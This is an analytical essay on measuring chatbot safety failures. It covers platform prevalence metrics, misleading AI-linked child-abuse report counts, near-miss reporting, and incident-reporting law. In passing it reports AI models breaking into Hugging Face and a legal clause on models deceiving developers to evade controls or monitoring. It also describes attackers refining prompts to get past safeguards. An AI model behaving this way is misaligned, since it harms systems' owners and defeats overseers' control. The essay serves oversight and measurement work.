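Social media companies had a similar problem with removal counts. By April 2021, YouTube had removed 83 million videos since it began publishing enforcement reports in 2018. A rise in removals could come from more harmful uploads, better detection or a stricter policy. The total also counted a video nobody had watched the same as one that had reached a million people.

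Facebook began publishing *prevalence*, the share of all views that are of content that breaks its rules, in 2018. In late 2020 it estimated that hate speech made up 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views. YouTube followed in April 2021 with its *violative view rate*, the share of views that go to videos that break its rules. To calculate it, YouTube has reviewers label a sample of videos, including ones its detectors never flagged. The rate for the last quarter of 2020 was 0.16% to 0.18%, more than 70% lower than three years earlier.

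Unlike the removal counts, these rates measure what viewers encountered, so deleting thousands of unwatched videos doesn't affect them, and they include material that the detectors missed. Facebook's figures on hate speech show how much the missed material can matter. The company had said it found about 97% of the hate speech it removed before any user reported it. In October 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported internal estimates that its automated systems removed posts accounting for only 3 to 5% of the views of hate speech. Both figures could be true, because the 97% leaves out hate speech that Facebook never removed. Facebook replied that prevalence was the better measure and that it had fallen by almost half.

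Critics still objected that the companies wrote the rules, labelled the samples and published the results without letting outsiders check them. A small percentage can also represent many views, since 0.16% of a billion is 1.6 million. An average can hide much higher exposure in one country or group of users, and content that is harmful but allowed isn't counted. In 2019 the Data Transparency Advisory Group, a group of academics who reviewed Facebook's metrics at its request, considered prevalence a reasonable measure but recommended that Facebook also publish the accuracy of its decisions and account for severity.

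The word "prevalence" can mislead when applied to chatbots, because Facebook's prevalence describes what people were shown, while OpenAI's 0.15% describes what people said. The closest chatbot equivalent to the violative view rate would be the share of all replies that are delivered failures. In the original hypothetical month, this was 210 in 1,000,000, or about 2 in 10,000.

That share is worth publishing, but it is less informative for a chatbot than for a video site. YouTube doesn't make its users' videos, but a chatbot's model writes every reply, so readers also need to know how often the model fails when someone asks for something harmful. Views are also a poor measure of the harm a chatbot does. A video can harm a million viewers, while a chatbot's reply usually has one reader, who may have asked for it in order to hurt other people.

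Chatbot companies' figures are also harder for outsiders to check, because the conversations are private, whereas anyone can watch a public video and argue that YouTube mislabelled it. To verify a company's failure rate, an auditor would have to read a random sample of conversations, including some from people who had told nobody else about their distress.

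## A worked case: the count of AI-related child abuse reports

In 2025, a combined count of AI-related reports misled newspapers, politicians and researchers for six months. The reports went to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit, has run since 1998. By law, US technology companies must report to it any child sexual abuse material (CSAM) they become aware of, and NCMEC makes the reports available to the police. The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports of all kinds in 2025.

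### One checkbox

The companies' reporting form has a box labelled "Generative AI". According to the technical documentation, ticking it means that a file contains content believed to be AI-generated. But companies tick it for several reasons, as Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn learned when she and her colleagues interviewed companies and NCMEC for a study. Her *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* gives examples: a model produced a new abuse image, a user typed a request for one, a user tried to upload a known image as part of a prompt, or the company found known images in the data it was collecting to train a model. The form has an optional free-text field where the company can explain which of these happened.

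NCMEC counted 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. In July 2025, *The New York Times* reported a count of 485,000 for the first half of that year. Amazon had sent 380,000 of them and OpenAI about 75,000. The newspaper wrote in its headline that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were "flooding the internet".

Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* describes what followed. The *Times* ran a correction the next day explaining that the 485,000 also included attempts to create such material, but it left out the largest category, material in training data. NCMEC called the numbers an "alarming increase" in a blog post that didn't break them down. A press release for a US Senate bill then cited the *Times* article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading fast.

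### What Amazon had found

In January 2026, Bloomberg described the contents of Amazon's reports in an investigation that The Star reprinted as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). According to Amazon, none of the reports concerned AI-generated material. Its software had scanned data gathered for training AI models, using a method called *hashing*, which reduces each file to a short code and compares it with the codes of known abuse images of real victims. About 99.97% of the reports came from such scans of outside data, and Amazon removed the material before training. These reports therefore don't record users' requests to a model or a model's responses.

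Amazon also set a loose matching threshold to avoid missing anything, and says this produced a high percentage of false positives. Some of the 380,000 reports therefore involved no abuse material.

Pfefferkorn calculated that at least 78% of the 485,000 reports involved no AI-generated material. The 2024 figure of 67,000 may have the same problem. Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports that year, which would be 46% of the total if it ticked the box on all of them.

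The scan searched training data for copies of known images, so it can't show what Amazon's models produce and isn't evidence that they are safe. Amazon says separately that it is "not aware of any instances" of its models generating abuse material, but this is weaker evidence than a search for such output that found none.

Some critics then overstated the opposite case. Pfefferkorn wrote that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated CSAM, and Techdirt concluded that the real volume of reports was apparently very small. Both quoted Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, as saying that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". She may have been talking only about training data, since OpenAI alone had sent 75,000 reports in six months. Amazon's reports were not evidence of a surge in AI-generated images, but the number of such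 images may still have increased.

### NCMEC's breakdown

NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops*, published in March 2026, breaks down the reports for all of 2025. The last column below is an interpretation, since NCMEC doesn't sort its rows this way.

| What the reports concerned | Reports in 2025 | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions from Amazon's AI division | 1.1 million | Training data |
| Abuse material that companies found in training data (without Amazon's reports) | more than 12,000 | Training data |
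| Users altering or manipulating abuse files with AI tools, without text prompts | more than 145,000 | Upload |
| Users trying to generate abuse material by uploading images and using text prompts | more than 30,000 | Attempt |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | more than 7,000 | Completion |
| Other uses of AI, such as grooming by chat | more than 3,000 | Unknown |
| Some connection with AI, but too little detail to tell what | more than 133,000 | Unknown |
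| **NCMEC's total** | **more than 1.5 million** | |

Only about one report in 200 is in the completion row, and even that row is not a count of model failures. A person can possess an image that another company's model made, so the company reporting it may only have stored the file.

The upload row is the hardest to classify. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* describes the same 145,000 reports as cases of users who "engage or alter" an abuse file. If a user uploads such a file and the model refuses the request, the user has arguably engaged with the file but not altered it. The row may therefore contain many successful alterations or very few.

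The rows also don't add up to the total. Without Amazon's, they come to 330,000, but subtracting Amazon's 1.1 million from the total of 1.5 million leaves 400,000. Every row is a minimum, but if NCMEC rounded each one down to the nearest thousand, that explains less than 6,000 of the missing 70,000. Rounding in the two large totals could explain the rest, but it's more likely that the row of 133,000 reports in which NCMEC couldn't determine AI's role is too low. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) puts that number at more than 200,000, which would bring the sum to about 397,000. If that figure is right, NCMEC couldn't determine AI's role in about half of the reports that didn't come from Amazon.

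NCMEC has since published another combined count in its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. The count excludes Amazon's submissions and totals "more than 182,000" reports of offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI-made abuse material. This appears to be the sum of the upload, attempt and completion rows. About 80% of it comes from the upload row and 4% from the completion row, so doubling the number of reports about finished images would raise the total by only about 4%.

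### A rise of 8,411%

In November 2026, the research institute Childlight published a new comparison based on NCMEC's figures, showing an 8,411% increase from 4,700 reports in 2023 to about 400,000 in 2025. The 2025 figure matches NCMEC's total without Amazon's 1.1 million reports, so the largest source of confusion is gone. The remaining reports are still a mixture of uploads, attempts, completions, training data and unknowns.

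Childlight's *2026 Into the Light Index on Global Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse* (2026) nevertheless presents the 8,411% on its main page as a rise in reports of "AI-generated CSAM". Fewer than 2% of the 400,000 reports are in NCMEC's row for generating or possessing such material. According to EconoTimes, Childlight cautions that reporting practices can make the figures look like a surge in AI-generated material. That caution is correct and should have appeared next to the percentage. IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026) used the more accurate term "AI-linked", but its headline also mentioned children targeted through fake images, so a reader could easily assume that the reports were about such cases.

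The 2023 baseline is also a problem. NCMEC began tracking these reports in January 2023 but didn't give companies the option to flag an image or video as AI-generated until October. Some of the later growth must come from companies learning to use the form, which creates a break in the series, as a new detector does. The small base also makes the percentage very sensitive to cases missed in the first year. If companies had identified twice as many AI-related cases in 2023, the increase would have been 4,155%.

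### OpenAI's reports

A single company's figures avoid some of these problems, because one team fills in the form. OpenAI has published its reports to the CyberTipline for the first half of each of the last three years:

| January to June | Reports | Pieces of content | Content per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

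Between 2024 and 2025, the number of reports grew 79-fold, but the number of pieces of content grew only 23-fold. The number of pieces per report fell from more than three to about one, so dividing the same material among more reports may account for much of the 79-fold rise. Neither column counts offenders. OpenAI says it may send several reports about the same user or piece of content, and that it also counts supplements to earlier reports.

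The figures cover what users send as well as anything the model makes. OpenAI says in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) that it reports all instances of CSAM, "including uploads and requests". Some users upload abuse images and ask the model to describe them. OpenAI uses hash matching and a classifier made by Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, to detect such files and stop the model from complying. It still reports these users, so the figures include attempts that failed.

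Ars Technica's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, a reprint of a WIRED article, compares the 2024 and 2025 figures. OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told WIRED that reports rose because more people were using the products, more of the products accepted image uploads, and the company had invested in late 2024 in its capacity to review and act on reports. The head of ChatGPT said in August 2025 that weekly users had quadrupled in a year. If users grew about as much between the two half-years, reported content per user rose roughly sixfold. New upload features, better detection and a greater share of users seeking such material could each explain part of this rise, but the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

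An invented example shows how far such a count can rise while the model stays the same:

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 100 million | 200 million | × 2 |
| Abusive uploads and requests per million users | 100 | 150 | × 1.5 |
| Abusive uploads and requests | 10,000 | 30,000 | × 3 |
| Share that the company detects | 50% | 80% | × 1.6 |
| **Reports** | **5,000** | **24,000** | **× 4.8** |

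This calculation doesn't use the model's failure rate. If the model complied with 1% of the uploads and requests in both years, there would be 100 harmful completions in the first year and 300 in the second. If an update raised the rate to 5% for the second year, there would be 1,500 harmful completions that year, but the company would still send 24,000 reports, provided it detected the same share of uploads and requests.

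OpenAI's 69% rise between 2025 and 2026 is equally hard to interpret. For instance, the company released Sora 2, a new version of its video generator, along with an app for it in September 2025, so reports about that release could have been counted only in the 2026 figure.

For most kinds of harm, a company could send the same harmful requests to the old and new versions of its model to see whether the model had changed. OpenAI says US law prevents it from doing this with CSAM, because creating or possessing the material is illegal even if it is simulated or made for a test. Records of real use are therefore more important for CSAM than for most other harms. OpenAI could divide its reports into uploads, requests that produced nothing, and requests that produced abuse material. The last group would be direct evidence about the model and its filters.

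### Images that people have checked

The count kept by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK organisation that finds abuse material online and works to have it removed, is much closer to a count of completions. Its analysts assess images against UK law and record which are AI-generated. The count therefore excludes attempts that produced nothing and ordinary photographs in training sets. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports 4,586 realistic AI-generated images for 2025, about 1% of all the abuse images the organisation acted on.

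The IWF confirmed 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). News reports described this as a 40% rise on the whole of 2025. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives the 2025 total as 4,512, slightly below the figure in the IWF's annual data. The 40% figure understates the increase because it compares six months with twelve. The IWF confirmed about 2.8 times as many images per month as in 2025.

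However, 2025 was a low year for images. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives 8,029 AI-generated images and videos for 2025, 14% more than the year before. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) reports that videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025. Together these figures imply about 7,000 images in 2024, so images fell by roughly a third in 2025 while videos increased, which the 14% rise in the total doesn't show. The monthly rate for images in early 2026 was still about 1.8 times the 2024 rate, so images rose relative to either year, though by less relative to 2024.

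The IWF's counts also depend on where its analysts look, and one person can publish a large set of images of the same child. Analysts may miss some AI-generated images because these increasingly look like ordinary photographs. But children's own reports also point to a rise. By early October, the Report Remove service, which works to block explicit images from circulating online, had received more reports from children about faked images of themselves than in all of 2025.

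None of this shows whether any particular company's model got worse. An image found online seldom comes with a record of the model that made it. Some offenders also run freely downloadable models on their own computers, where no company's filter applies, so the number of images could rise even if every commercial chatbot became safer.

Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's own staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that sent the files had marked only about 11,000. Amazon's reports can't have contributed to either number, because they came without files. The companies' marks were therefore wrong in both directions, because Amazon ticked the AI box for material that wasn't AI-generated and most AI-generated files arrived unmarked. The 158,000 is a three-year total, so it shows that the problem is large but not how fast it is growing.

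### Pfefferkorn's proposal and NCMEC's reply

Pfefferkorn wrote to NCMEC on the day Bloomberg published its investigation, asking it to replace the single checkbox with something more specific so that companies could easily state AI's role in each case. With such a form, Amazon could have marked its reports from the start as known material from training data.

NCMEC replied promptly that it was at an early stage of a multi-year project to modernise its reporting systems and allow "more granular and clearer reporting". It added that companies decide almost entirely for themselves what to enter, so the quality of a report depends on the information they provide. Amazon's reports had included neither the file nor its hash. NCMEC also said it had learned about the false positives only the week before.

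The companies' 11,000 marks support NCMEC's argument. The companies had a way to flag AI-generated files for more than two years and seldom used it correctly, so they might leave optional new boxes empty too. Amazon's case supports Pfefferkorn's argument, because all its training-data reports came from the same process and one automatic setting would have labelled more than a million of them. A required field with "unknown" as an option would meet both concerns, since companies would have to answer but would not have to guess.

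NCMEC could also have prevented much of the confusion without changing the form. It knew that most of the reports came from Amazon and how little they contained, and it could have said so when it published the 485,000 figure. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon says it told NCMEC in 2024, when it set up a separate channel for these reports, that they would not contain enough information to act on. In its reply to Pfefferkorn, NCMEC does not dispute this but blames Amazon for choosing not to give detail.

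Childlight also recommends new categories: fully synthetic images, altered images of identifiable children, and mixtures of real and synthetic material. These would help investigators, but they describe the image rather than how it came to be reported. Neither Amazon's matches nor a request that the model refused would fit any of them. To judge a model, a reader also needs to know where the company found the material and whether the model produced anything.

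Better reporting will change the totals. NCMEC says Amazon's reports improved significantly in early 2026. If Amazon also tightened its matching threshold, the number of AI-related reports could fall by hundreds of thousands without any change in what users attempt or what models produce.

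## Why attempts should still be counted, and how to report them

The count of AI-related reports to the CyberTipline misled people because it combined attempts, finished images and training data. The attempts still belonged in the record, because someone who asks a chatbot for child abuse images may be a danger to children even if the model refuses, and the police can't investigate a request that nobody reports.

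OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) recommends that US states make it clearly illegal to try to produce child sexual abuse material with AI, even when a safeguard blocks the result. It also recommends that AI companies detect people who repeatedly probe a system or refine their wording to get past its safeguards, so that the companies can intervene before anyone makes an image.

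Counting attempts is useful for other kinds of harm too. The counts show what people want to misuse a system for and help a company decide which filters to improve first. They can also give early warning of a new technique. If 300 accounts send the same odd paragraph in one week, a trick is probably circulating, and the company can respond before someone finds a version that works.

Counting attempts also helps identify persistent offenders. Suppose the 10,000 harmful requests in the hypothetical month came from 2,500 accounts, and 50 of those accounts sent 4,000 of them. Investigators would want to start with those 50, but a list of delivered failures would leave out any account whose attempts had not yet succeeded.

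### Attempts as near misses

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. A 1974 crash taught airlines the value of recording near misses. On 1 December, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board, after the crew misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks before, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. According to NASA ASRS's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then paid NASA to run a confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in 1976 and now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month.

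NASA ASRS's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains that incident reports are worth having because incidents are much more common than accidents and the crews survive to describe them. The same reasoning applies to AI failures that are too rare to measure. Suppose a company receives 1,000 requests a month for help with chemical weapons. Its output filter stops 40 harmful completions in the first month and 80 in the second, and no harmful answer reaches a user in either month. Chance could plausibly account for a difference of about 21, but the difference here is 40, so something has probably changed even though delivered failures stayed at zero.

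If the filter misses one harmful completion in 100, the expected number of delivered failures has doubled from about 0.4 to 0.8 a month. A company that waited for delivered failures could take years to notice the increase. This estimate assumes the filter catches the new completions as reliably as the old ones, which the company would have to test.

Some blocked attempts came much closer to causing harm than others. In the original staged system, the input filter blocked 6,000 harmful requests, most of which the model would have handled safely anyway. The output filter blocked 400 harmful completions that no other safeguard would have kept from users. The first crew's escape in 1974 is more like those completions than the blocked requests, because the crew, like the model, had already made the dangerous mistake. A company that can investigate only a few hundred cases should start with the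 400 completions.

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses, unlike more mature high-risk industries. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends easy reporting channels, protection for people who raise concerns, and a routine for turning their reports into new tests and policies.

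### More reports can mean better reporting

Near-miss reports are good for finding hazards but bad for measuring trends. The FAA advises against using data from its own reporting system to measure trends, because many people who see an incident never report it, and witnesses vary in how aware they are of the system and how motivated they are to use it.

Hospitals have the same problem. NHS England (2020) recorded 12.4% more patient safety incidents in one quarter than a year earlier, and attributed such increases to a better reporting culture rather than less safe care. When reports fell by 6.1% in the first year of the pandemic, NHS England (2021) warned that a decrease does not show that care has become safer. A low count can be a sign of under-reporting. *Is the future of general practice safe for patients?* cites 8,383 incidents reported from English general practice in a year, about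 one per practice. It is hard to believe that so little went wrong, and staff in one interview study said they had little time to report incidents and saw little benefit in it.

Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, analysed 5.88 million reports from English hospitals. They found practically no correlation between hospitals' reporting rates and their mortality (−0.01). Reporting rates were somewhat higher in hospitals where staff said management encouraged reporting (a correlation of 0.26) and somewhat lower in those that punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). These correlations are weak, so culture explains only a small part of the differences in reporting rates, but the study does not support treating a high count as a sign of danger.

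Classifiers find most harmful requests to a chatbot, so most detection doesn't depend on people who might fear punishment for reporting. But a more sensitive classifier raises the count, just as more open reporting does in a hospital, and the people who set the classifier's threshold may have reasons to keep the count low.

All of this supports counting attempts in a separate column. In the data that Howell and colleagues studied, 70.3% of reported hospital incidents caused no harm and 0.9% caused severe harm or death. If staff began reporting twice as many harmless incidents, the total would rise by 70% without another patient being hurt. Judging hospitals by that total would penalise staff for reporting more.

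### When attempts and failures affect each other

A change in the failure rate can change the number of attempts, even when a report lists the two in separate columns. People who learn of a weakness try to exploit it, and people who get a refusal may rephrase the request, give up or go elsewhere.

Suppose 1,000 people attack a chatbot, each stopping after the first success or after ten tries, and every try has the same chance of success. Then the company improves its model:

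| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Failure rate per try | 20% | 5% |
| Average tries per attacker | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| Harmful requests | 4,463 | 8,025 |
| Delivered failures | 893 | 401 |

Harmful requests rise by 80% without any new attackers, because the existing ones now need more tries. Splitting the change into volume and rate, as for the monthly figures earlier, gives a rate effect of −937 and a volume effect of +445. The arithmetic is correct, but the improvement in the model caused both effects. It therefore prevented 492 failures rather than 937, and the volume effect should not be attributed to a separate wave of attacks.

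A weakness can also attract attempts. Suppose a trick that works on 20% of tries appears on a forum, and people use it 5,000 times in a month that would otherwise have had 10,000 harmful requests and 200 failures. The trick adds 1,000 failures. The split assigns 750 of them to the higher rate and 250 to the higher volume, even though the trick caused those 250 too.

Bans can move attackers to a rival's service, or to an open model on their own computers. If the most skilled attackers move to a rival, the number of attempts and the failure rate will both fall at the company that banned them, while the rival's figures will get worse even though its model hasn't changed. There seems to be no public measurement of how many banned users move, so a drop in attempts after bans is weak evidence that fewer people want to do harm.

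A company can get better evidence of whether a fix caused a change in failures by first giving it to a randomly chosen half of its accounts. It would then compare delivered failures per account between the two halves, which would include any effect of the fix on how often people try attacks. Attackers with accounts in both halves would make the comparison less accurate. For a serious weakness, such as one that produces instructions for weapons, leaving half the accounts without the fix would be irresponsible, and the company would have to settle for comparing failures before and after the fix.

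### How a company could improve its figures without improving its system

A company that other people judge by a combined count can lower it by detecting less. It can also lower its failure rate by labelling more easy requests as attacks. Suppose it does one or the other in the hypothetical month:

| | Accurate labels | Detector misses 5,000 refused requests | 10,000 harmless requests labelled as attacks |
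|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in the report | 10,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Failures on those requests | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Combined count, with 10 unprompted failures | 10,210 | 5,210 | 20,210 |
| Failure rate on harmful requests | 2% | 4% | 1% |

Each method improves one figure and worsens the other, so publishing both makes either method easier to notice. However, a real change in the requests could produce the same pattern.

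To check for weak detection, people should label a random sample of all conversations without seeing the detector's verdicts. For example, a company might report 5,000 harmful requests in 1,000,000 conversations, a prevalence of 0.5%. If the true prevalence were 1%, people labeling a sample of 10,000 would expect to find about 100 harmful requests, plus or minus 20, rather than the 50 implied by the company's figure.

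An outside reviewer can check for padding with easy requests by drawing 200 of the "harmful requests" at random and trying to name the policy clause each one breaks. In the padded month, about 100 of them would break no clause. The company should also publish delivered failures per million conversations, which would be 210 in all three columns because it doesn't depend on how requests are labeled.

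Neither check would detect a judge that overlooks harmful answers. If the judge missed half the delivered failures, both the combined count and the failure rate would fall. The company can test the judge on known failures, and it should count failures that users and outsiders report. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. Production incidents include much more than harmful answers, so the percentage may not apply here, but it suggests that automatic monitoring misses a lot.

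Regulators and customers influence these incentives by how they react to a high count. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a review of research on incident reporting, found that fear of the consequences was a dominant concern among nurses. The FAA offers limited immunity from enforcement to people who report an incident within ten days. The European Commission says that reporting a serious AI incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* questions whether this will hold in practice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies' responses to major incidents separately from their reporting of serious ones, so a company can get credit for openness even if it handled an incident badly.

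### What the law makes reportable

The main laws on advanced AI mostly require reports of serious harm. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm. The law defines this as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model does one of several listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon.
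3. Developers or users lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't apply to tests designed to elicit such behaviour.

Only the fourth kind can be reportable when nobody has been harmed. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, uses the same four-part definition but sets a shorter deadline. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

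Companies can voluntarily use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes cases where a model directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental-rights obligations.

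The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also covers near misses, which its glossary, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines as situations in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Under the code, a company need not report each near miss, but it includes near-miss data in its report on a serious incident if the two are plausibly connected. If a near miss seriously undermines the company's justification of the model's risks, the company must also update its Model Report, the document that presents that justification to the EU's AI Office.

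| What happened | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter blocks an attempt | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable alone; may count as a near miss |
| A filter stops a harmful completion | Only if the case meets the deception clause | Same as California | Not reportable alone; may count as a near miss |
| A harmful completion reaches a user but causes no harm | Only if the case meets the deception clause | Same as California | Not reportable alone; may count as a near miss |
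| Actual harm | Only the kinds listed above | Same as California | Any serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

If one person dies after following a chatbot's advice, the EU code gives the company ten days to report once it knows or has good reason to suspect that its model was involved. The same death would normally fall outside the Californian and New York definitions, because nobody stole the model or lost control of it, and one death is far below the catastrophic threshold.

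OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and nobody is known to have been injured. Under SB 53, the break-in would probably count only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and the case met the rest of that clause. The EU code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, so the break-in would probably be reportable if the code covered those models.

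*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an assessment of AI rules, judges incident reporting partly on whether it explicitly covers near misses, hazardous situations or precursors of major risks. The EU code partly meets this criterion, but its definition of a near miss is vague. One company could count every blocked question about nerve agents as a near miss, while another could decide that none of them came close to causing a serious incident, so their totals would not be comparable.

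California is due to publish anonymised, aggregated information about critical safety incidents every year from 2027, and New York from 2028. Even if California's first report lists no incidents, users could still have received thousands of harmful answers, so these state reports can't replace a company's own figures on attempts and failures.

### A one-page report

A company could put its monthly figures on one page. This version uses the original staged system and assumes that the detectors make no errors:

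| Measure | Count | Rate | 95% interval for the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000,000 | | |
| **Harmful requests** | **10,000** | 1% of conversations | 9,800 to 10,200 |
| Accounts that sent them | 2,500 | | |
| Blocked by the input filter | 6,000 | 60% of harmful requests | 5,850 to 6,150 |
| Refused or answered safely by the model | 3,400 | 85% of those that reached the model | 3,290 to 3,510 |
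| Harmful completions stopped by the output filter | 400 | 67% of harmful completions | 360 to 440 |
| **Delivered failures on harmful requests** | **200** | 2% of harmful requests | 172 to 228 |
| **Unprompted failures** | **10** | 1 in 99,000 harmless requests | 5 to 18 |
| Harmless requests wrongly blocked | 4,950 | 0.5% of harmless requests | 4,810 to 5,090 |
| Harmful completions expected without the input filter, from a rerun of 600 blocked requests | 720 | 7.2% of harmful requests | 650 to 820 |
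| Detector and policy versions | Request classifier 3.1, answer judge 2.4, policy of 1 March | No change since last month | |

The page deliberately has no total of "safety events". The rerun figure is the one to use for judging the model itself.

The intervals cover only chance. A real company's should be wider, to allow for sampling and for the judge's errors.

When the detector or policy changes, the page should show the results from both versions for the same month. NHS England's figures had a similar break when it replaced its national reporting system. Its *Data principles* warn against comparing the new data directly with the old, because the definitions changed.

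The 200 delivered failures also need a breakdown by severity. NHS England, which recorded 829,300 events between January and March 2026, groups its patient safety incidents by the worst physical harm in each. A company that runs agents also needs rows for exposures to planted instructions and for ordinary task runs, with the number of failures in each.
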